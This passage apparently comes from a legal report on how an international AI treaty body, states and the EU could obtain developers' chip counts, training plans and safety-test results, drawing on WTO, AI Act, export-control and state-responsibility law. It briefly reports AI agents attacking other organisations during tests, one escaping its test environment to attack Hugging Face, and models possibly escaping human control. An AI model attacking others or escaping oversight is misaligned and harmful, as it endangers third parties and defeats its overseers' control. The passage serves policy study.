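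M could also invoke the GATT's security exception. When China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security. But a WTO panel had already held in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could review whether the exception's conditions, such as an emergency in international relations, were met. D's failure to answer a question about its chip count would probably not qualify as an emergency.

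Even if N won, it might gain little. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so M could block the ruling by appealing, unless it had agreed to another appeal procedure. N would do better to retaliate, for example by restricting exports of minerals that M's chipmakers need.

Outside trade law, N would have even less to rely on. In 1986, the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo against Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention.

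### What the European Union can demand

The European Union (EU) already requires information from AI developers based outside it. Because states created the EU by treaty, this requirement is the closest existing parallel to the body's request to D. But the EU can impose it because the EU controls access to a market of about 450 million people, and the body would have no market of its own.

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind chatbots, on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These companies must keep technical documentation, including the amount of computation used for training. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer based elsewhere normally has to appoint a representative in the EU.

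The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. *Article 91* lets the Commission request the required documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what information it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The developer or its representative "shall supply the information requested".

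*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If D's turnover were €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page.

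The European Commission can obtain safety data by testing a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for access to source code and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This access may be as extensive as that of the developer's own employees, and the Commission can require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. An international body that received the results would not have to rely on D's account of its own tests.

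These powers fit models on the market better than a run that D is still planning. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked other organisations during tests, some lawyers argued that the AI Act did not cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official responded that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example. That reading is broad, and a developer might well challenge it in court.

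The Commission may still hear about D's run early. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This would help if D meant to sell the new model in the EU. If D kept the model for its own research or sold it only outside the EU, the Commission could probably ask only about the earlier models that D sells in the EU. Companies sometimes keep products out of the EU. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its next models that could handle images there because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable.

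### The first requests

The AI Office gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some questions were about copyright, and the safety questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside testers and how they monitored models after release.

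It is slightly unclear how binding these first letters were. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, says they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that for some other AI systems, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request, only one that the AI Office issues by formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models and requires the developer to answer. Euractiv reports that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. D might therefore be able to ignore the first letter without an immediate penalty, but this would only give it more time.

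In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the Commission's requests. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa, states that the Commission had also made binding requests to several Chinese companies. None of these companies' home states had accepted any duty to the EU to make them answer.

By early November, the companies had answered the first set of questions and the AI Office was still analysing the replies, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents their agents had caused, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press,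 and said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to answer does not help much when the developer itself has missed the facts.

The companies were still more responsive than those that received Francesca Albanese's letters. Albanese could not fine companies for ignoring her, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that D would take a regulator in a large market more seriously than an international expert.

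### Data on servers in China

D might tell the Commission that the information is on servers in N, beyond the EU's reach. The EU's courts are considering a similar argument from Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The Commission suspected that Chinese subsidies gave Nuctech an unfair advantage, and in April 2024 it inspected the company's offices in Poland and the Netherlands under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation.

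The inspectors asked Nuctech for the contents of employees' mailboxes. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies*, Nuctech refused because the data was on its parent company's servers in China, and said handing it over would break Chinese law. A company that obstructs such an inspection risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, and further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

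Nuctech's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend it in the meantime. On 12 August 2024, the court's president refused the suspension. Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Order Highlights the European Commission’s Extensive “Dawn Raid” Powers* (2024) explains that under the order, the Commission must have access to such a company's information even if the information is on servers outside the EU. Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) notes that the president also found no evidence that the subsidiaries could not reach the data in China. The EU's highest court later rejected Nuctech's appeal, according to Reuters' *Chinese security firm Nuctech loses appeal against EU inspection*.

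These decisions only settled whether the inspection could continue while the case was pending (DLA Piper, 2024). The General Court held a hearing on the main case in April 2026. *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (Crofts, 2026) reports that Nuctech argued the Commission was interfering with a company's freedom to organise its own IT systems. The Commission's lawyers replied that businesses active in the EU market must follow its rules and not hinder investigations. The court had not ruled by June, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*. If it agrees with Nuctech, the Commission will need another way to reach data that a parent company holds abroad.

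A ruling for the Commission would help it against D only if D had a presence in the EU like Nuctech's. Nuctech had offices that officials could enter and local staff who apparently could reach the parent's data. D might have only the representative that the AI Act requires, who could pass on a request but might have no access to D's systems. The Commission could still fine D, but courts in N would be unlikely to collect the fine. The Commission's best remaining threat would then be to exclude D's models from the EU market.

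M would have to check the wording of its own law if it wanted to do the same outside the EU. In 2021, Britain's Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its statutory powers to compel KBR, an American company with no presence in Britain, to hand over documents held abroad. In 2024, the English Court of Appeal allowed the competition regulator to demand information from the German carmakers BMW and Volkswagen under a different statute.

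### Whether the regulator may pass the data on

Even if D answers the Commission in full, the body still has nothing, because the Commission collected the information for its own investigation. The Commission also can't send D a request just because the body wants to know how many chips D has. Article 91 lets the Commission request only information that it needs to assess compliance with the AI Act, or that its scientific panel needs for its own tasks. If D's compliance did not depend on the number of its chips, the Commission would struggle to justify the question.

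The AI Act also imposes confidentiality. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167* page, everyone who applies the act should, as a general principle, protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the Commission opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, the 2026 implementing regulation bars it from disclosing business secrets unless the act or the rules on access to the case file allow it. A company that claims secrecy may have to justify the claim for each document and provide a version with the secrets removed. If it does neither, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

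Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU governments share confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. An international body is not a regulatory authority of a third country on any natural reading. The Commission might argue that the clause should cover an organisation that such countries had set up together, but D would have a good case for keeping its test results from the body.

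The simplest solution is for D to let the Commission share its information with the body. Companies in merger cases often let competition authorities in different countries share their confidential files because they want quick and consistent decisions. D might do the same to avoid answering the same questions several times. Without D's permission, the Commission could still give the body figures that did not reveal any one company's secrets, such as the number of models on the EU market whose training exceeded 10^26 FLOP. This would help the body follow the industry as a whole but would not reveal what D was planning.

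The EU could also join the AI treaty and accept a clause requiring it to share the data. Agreements the EU concludes bind its institutions and take priority over ordinary EU legislation, including the AI Act. The clause would need to name the data and protect them properly, and the EU might still have to amend the act to let the Commission ask questions on the body's behalf. M could write the same permission into its reporting law from the start. D would then know before entering M's market that its answers might go to the body.

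N might eventually prefer to manage the reporting itself. In 2010, the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on certain payments from America unless they reported their American customers' accounts. Many banks couldn't comply without breaking their own countries' laws. More than 100 governments then reached agreements with the United States. Under the more common type, banks report to their own tax authority, which forwards the data. If D faced similar demands in several large markets, N could collect the data under its own law and agree with the body on what to send, who could see it and what D could keep secret.

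## Grounds for refusal, and what can follow one

State N and Developer D need a reason to refuse only if they have a duty to answer, for example because custom requires N to warn State M about a dangerous project or because N has agreed to report D's chips. Reasons also matter in negotiations because the body may be able to change its question to meet an objection.

### National security and industrial secrets

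Article 14 of the 2001 draft articles on cross-border harm would let N withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. N would still have to cooperate in good faith and give M "as much information as possible under the circumstances". According to the International Law Commission, N could still provide, for example, a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm.

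This exception is fairly wide for a company like D, although the Commission calls it narrow. On a natural reading, information that "concerns" intellectual property does not have to be vital to anything, and according to the commentary, national law normally determines what counts as an industrial secret. N could therefore withhold most technical details of D's work, but it could not use the exception to withhold everything.

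Article 31 of the UN Watercourses Convention gives states less room to refuse. According to the Convention's *Article 31* page, a state may withhold only data "vital to its national defence or security", and it has the same duty to provide as much as possible. The Convention's website gives the example of a state that wants to test a new way of generating hydropower and hopes to secure intellectual property rights in it. The state cannot refuse to tell its downstream neighbour how the test will affect the river just because the technology is commercially valuable. Even if the technology were vital to its defence, the state would have to describe the effects in general terms.

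M might prefer that rule, but N could reply that it applies to rivers and that the Commission deliberately added industrial secrets to its later text, which was written for hazardous activities in general.

A state usually has wide discretion over its own security, though a court can check whether it used that discretion properly. In 2008, the International Court of Justice decided a case in which Djibouti had asked France for a judicial file on the death of a French judge. A treaty between them allowed either state to refuse if it thought helping would harm its security or other essential interests. The Court accepted France's reasons, since the file contained intelligence documents, and France did not have to hand it over. But the Court also held that France had broken the treaty by giving no reasons in its refusal letter.

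If N owed M a similar explanation, it could withhold the address of D's site and explain that the site is near a military base. Citing only "security reasons" would probably not be enough.

### Trade secrets

D would probably object that the data are trade secrets. The main international rule is Article 39 of the WTO's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS. It protects information that is secret and has commercial value because it is secret, if the holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. WTO members must let companies prevent others from disclosing, acquiring or using such information without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A note to the article gives breach of contract and breach of confidence as examples.

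This protects D against a competitor that bribes an engineer for D's training code. It does not give D a right to refuse a lawful government demand. It also has little bearing on an open request from the body, because D consents to disclosure if it chooses to answer.

Article 39 is a bigger problem for the body if one of D's employees leaks the information, because the note also covers third parties that acquire a secret knowing that someone broke a confidence to provide it. MIRI's draft relies partly on whistleblowers, whom the body's members would need to protect by law. A 2016 US statute may not be enough, because it protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected violation of law, but does not mention international organisations.

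TRIPS also requires governments to protect test data submitted by companies against unfair commercial use, but allows disclosure where necessary to protect the public. The rule covers only certain new medicines and farm chemicals, so D could not rely on it for AI safety tests. An AI treaty could copy the rule, but D might object to the exception for protecting the public, because the body wants the results for that purpose.

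### Laws that forbid D to answer

A law in N may stop D from answering even if D is willing. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, for example, bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to "foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities" without official approval (China Daily's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The fine can reach 5 million yuan, or roughly $700,000, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). According to Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, legislators removed a condition in earlier drafts that the foreign authority must have requested the data, so D could not avoid the ban by volunteering the data.

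An AI body that can only ask questions is probably not a judicial or law enforcement authority under Article 36. But Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) leaves open whether a company needs approval even to give data directly to a private opponent in a foreign court case, so a cautious Chinese developer would ask its government before replying to the body. The European Commission fits the article's wording better because it can investigate and fine companies. D might therefore have more freedom to answer the body's voluntary request than the Commission's compulsory one.

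Other Chinese rules apply no matter who makes the request. For example, a company must pass an official security assessment before it exports data that the authorities have classed as "important".

The United States restricts transfers of sensitive technology through export controls, which can cover information as well as goods. In January 2025, the Commerce Department introduced a control on model weights. It required a licence for every destination and covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule containing this control and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

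By then, the Commerce Department had shown that it could restrict a model without publishing a rule. On 12 June 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

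If D were American and received a similar letter, it would need a licence to let the body's staff test its model, even over the internet, because US export rules treat international organisations as foreign persons. D could argue that the department had exceeded its powers. According to Mondaq, official advice since 2009 had been that remote access to software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the letter. But D would be unwise to ignore such a letter while waiting for a court to decide.

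Export controls are a much weaker reason to withhold the chip count. The rules on technology cover information needed to develop, produce or use something, and nobody could build D's model from the number of its chips. Export controls more plausibly cover training code and weights. Whether they cover safety tests could depend on how much detail is disclosed, since a statement that a model can find unknown software flaws reveals much less than instructions for making it do so.

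The US government can also classify information, but only if it owns or controls the information or had it produced. D's own plan for a training run would not normally qualify. If D tested its model for nuclear weapons knowledge with a government laboratory, the results might qualify.

These laws give D a good reason to refuse, but they are a poor reason for N to refuse because a state can't use its own law to excuse a breach of international law. The government that forbids D to answer can normally also permit it to, so if N says its law is the only obstacle, the body can ask N for a licence for D to answer.

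### Which data are easiest to withhold

The table ranks the data in the running case roughly from hardest to easiest to refuse. It also covers training code and weights, which the body has not asked D for but which MIRI's draft would require in some cases.

| Data | Best reason to refuse | What the body could ask for instead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Commercial secrecy, though suppliers know much of it | A range |
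| Site | Risk of attack or sabotage, though a large data centre is hard to hide | The region |
| Planned FLOP | Reveals D's plans to competitors | Whether the run will exceed a threshold |
| Test results | Details could help someone misuse the model | A summary of the dangers found and the safeguards |
| Training code | Trade secrets and possibly export controls | A check at D's premises |
| Weights | Anyone who copies them has the model | Tests on D's own computers |

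Which information N would most want to withhold depends on the treaty. If the treaty provides for military strikes on AI facilities, as MIRI's does, N would probably guard the site's location more closely than D's test results.

Article 14 also gives M a better claim to a summary of test results than the table suggests. N should still describe the risk and the possible harm, which is close to what such a summary contains. The number of chips is less secret, but N could describe the danger of D's model without it. N would not have to run new tests for M, but M could offer to pay for a new test of one of D's earlier models, since the UN Watercourses Convention's Article 12 guidance suggests that a state should pay for data it asks another state to produce.

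### Asking for less

Suppose D will use 73,000 H100s for 150 days and does not want to reveal either figure. The body could ask only whether D will use between 50,000 and 100,000 chips and whether the run will last less than six months. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 50,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in six months, and 100,000 about 6 × 10^26. The body would learn that the run was far above MIRI's ban at 10^24 and could well exceed 10^26. Competitors would learn much less about D's plans than from exact figures.

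A range is less useful close to a threshold. If the treaty restricted runs above 4 × 10^26, the body could not tell whether D's run was allowed. It could then ask D for a yes or no answer and check it against other evidence.

Inspectors could also examine information at D's premises without taking copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that inspectors with access to data centres could start counting chips immediately, whereas most of the technical methods it discusses need years of development. For example, future chips could prove roughly where they are by responding to servers around the world. This might reveal only their general area, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

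N might consider a visit more intrusive than a letter, even if nobody copied anything. A visit would still be subject to US export controls, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as transferring it. Inspectors could probably count D's servers without a licence, but they might need one to read its training code on a screen.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state limit a visit by covering sensitive equipment, logging off computers and allowing inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. D could similarly let inspectors count the servers in ten halls of their choice while keeping its screens switched off.

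Scher and Thiergart suggest doing safety tests in secure areas of AI chips, which would run only code that both sides have approved. The body could then test D's model without seeing its weights, and D would not see the body's confidential questions. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. The body would also need a way to confirm that D has supplied the model it actually uses.

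### What confidentiality the body must offer

D will want to know who can read its answer. Under MIRI's later draft, the United States and China would both see the replies, so a promise of confidentiality would mean little to a developer worried about either country. The body would need a clause that allowed only named staff to read data from non-parties and barred member governments from seeing the data. It would also have to limit its use of the data and say when it would destroy them. If it published totals, it would need to combine data from several developers, because a total for N would reveal D's figures if D were the only large developer there.

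Blaškić, the Yugoslav tribunal's case about subpoenas, offers a model for handling the most sensitive documents. The appeals judges refused to let states withhold evidence merely by invoking national security, but suggested that a single judge could examine a document in private and return it if it was irrelevant or too sensitive to use. Similarly, an AI body could appoint an expert acceptable to both N and the members. The expert would read D's test report and tell the staff only whether it supported D's summary.

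A promise of confidentiality is worth less to D if D can't get compensation when it's broken. The body's officials would probably have immunity from lawsuits in member states, and D could struggle to sue the body itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the head of the organisation can waive a staff member's immunity after a serious breach of confidentiality, but the organisation isn't liable for what its staff leak. D would have reason to ask for more protection than that, such as independent arbitration and a compensation fund. A leak of D's training code could cost D far more than a small organisation could pay, so the body has good reason not to collect the code.

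### If N had no duty to answer

If N had no duty to answer, it does not break international law by refusing. M may still respond with retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts, such as cancelling a joint research programme or a ministerial visit, or stopping voluntary aid to N. M does not have to prove a breach or give N notice.

Before withdrawing a benefit from N, M must check that it has not promised to provide it. If a treaty obliges M to fund the research programme until 2030, cancelling the programme early could breach that treaty. M must also check the trade conditions described earlier, particularly against WTO rules.

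The US chip rule of November 2026 shows how a government can attach adverse consequences to silence without creating an international duty to answer. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million by the rule's measure, equivalent to about 760 H100 chips at about 15,800 each.

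Exporters have to ask foreign data centres about their customers. A data centre can refuse, but the exporter must then resolve the doubt before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale reads the rule more strictly, as presuming that the exporter knows of a violation. On either reading, the data centre may lose its chips for not answering. Members of an AI treaty could treat a buyer that withheld its chip count the same way.

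### If N broke a duty

Suppose instead that custom required N to assess D's run and warn M, and N did neither. N owed the warning to M in particular, so M is an "injured" state and can demand it. The International Court of Justice said in its opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) that a state can be responsible for a breach whether or not the breach causes harm. Damage matters if M wants compensation. The breach does not end N's duty, so N would still owe the warning.

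Other states could complain only if N owed the duty to all states (an obligation *erga omnes*). The International Court of Justice held that the customary duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions is such an obligation, because all states have a common interest in shared resources such as the atmosphere and the high seas. An uninjured state can demand that the breach stop and that the injured states receive reparation, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

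It is unclear whether a court would extend this to AI. A data centre is not a shared resource, and an attack by D's model on M's power grid would mainly concern M. The argument is stronger if D's model might escape human control and threaten people everywhere, since every state would then have an interest in N's precautions. But anyone making this argument would first have to show that the duty to prevent harm covers such a danger.

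Even if M won, its remedy might be modest. In 2015, Nicaragua proved that Costa Rica should have assessed its road project, but for that breach the International Court of Justice only declared that Costa Rica had broken the law. A similar declaration about N would embarrass its government and strengthen the case for later requests, but would not give M the chip count.

### Countermeasures

M could also take countermeasures, which would normally be unlawful but are allowed in response to another state's breach. For example, M might suspend a treaty that gives N's airlines landing rights. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a separate text from 2001, set out the conditions. M must first call on N to comply, then tell N what it intends to do and offer to negotiate, although it can act at once if it urgently needs to protect its rights. M's response must be proportionate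 to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. M must stop once N complies, and it cannot use force or violate fundamental human rights.

In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected a countermeasure as disproportionate. Hungary had unlawfully abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river's water to its own power plant, which deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. If N had failed to send one assessment, M would likewise find it hard to justify suspending every treaty between them.

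M also takes a countermeasure at its own risk. If a court later finds that N had no duty to warn M about D's run, M will be the only state that broke the law. Retorsion would be much safer for M because it is so uncertain whether such a duty exists for AI. An uninjured state would take an even greater risk, because the Commission left open whether such states may take countermeasures.

### Why there may be no court

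M cannot take N to an international court unless N consents. States can consent for a single case, through a treaty that covers the dispute, or by a general declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Fewer than eighty states have made such declarations, often with exceptions. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with one, so M could not rely on a declaration to sue the United States or China. A state can also consent after another state files a case against it, as France did when Djibouti sued over the judicial file, but N would have little reason to.

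The International Court of Justice needs a state's consent to judge its conduct, however important the duty at stake. In 1995, the Court declined to decide Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented. The case concerned the right of peoples to self-determination, which each state owes a duty to the whole world to respect.

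The International Law Commission proposed a fact-finding commission for disputes about cross-border harm. Under Article 19 of its draft on prevention, M could request one if the two states had not agreed within six months on how to settle the dispute. If N refused to nominate a member, M could ask the UN Secretary-General after another three months to appoint a single person to do the fact-finding. Nine months could therefore pass before the fact-finding began, and D might have finished training by then. N would have to consider the findings in good faith, but they would not bind it. The procedure is only a proposal, so it would apply only if N accepted it.

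M might do better to persuade the General Assembly to ask the Court for an advisory opinion, as the Assembly did on climate change. This would require the support of other governments but not N's consent. The opinion would answer a general legal question and would not order N to disclose anything. But if the Court found that the duty to prevent harm extends to AI, M's next request would be much stronger.

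### What the body can do itself

The body has even less access to courts than M, because only states can be parties to contentious cases before the International Court of Justice. If N had signed an agreement with the body to provide D's chip count, the agreement could allow either side to take a dispute to arbitration. Without an agreement, the body would normally have no grounds for a claim.

The body can publish N's refusal if its rules allow it. It should also publish the question, so that readers can judge whether N refused a simple chip count or a demand for D's training code. Unless N had a duty to answer, the body should say that N "did not reply" rather than accuse it of non-compliance. Publication might still provoke N, and the consequences for staff can be severe, as when the United States sanctioned a UN expert.

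The body can also look for the information elsewhere. Under principles that the General Assembly adopted in 1986, a country does not need another's permission to photograph it from space. Satellite images can show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. If the images suggested that D's site could draw 140 megawatts, the body could estimate that the site could power at most about 100,000 H100s, but it would not know how many chips were inside.

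In 1993, IAEA officials showed the agency's board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, which had denied having such sites. An AI body that relied on one member's photographs would face suspicions of bias, so it should also buy commercial images and have its own analysts examine them.

Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for hidden data centres. D might be able to split a training run among many sites, but it would still have to get its chips from a few manufacturers. M's export records would help track those chips. The United States already requires monthly reports to its export control agency on certain shipments to American-owned companies in Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, according to WilmerHale.

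If M's records showed that its exporters had sent 100,000 chips to a site with enough power for them, the body would have a fairly good estimate without N's help. But it could get the results of D's safety tests only from D, a government that had them, or an employee willing to disclose them.
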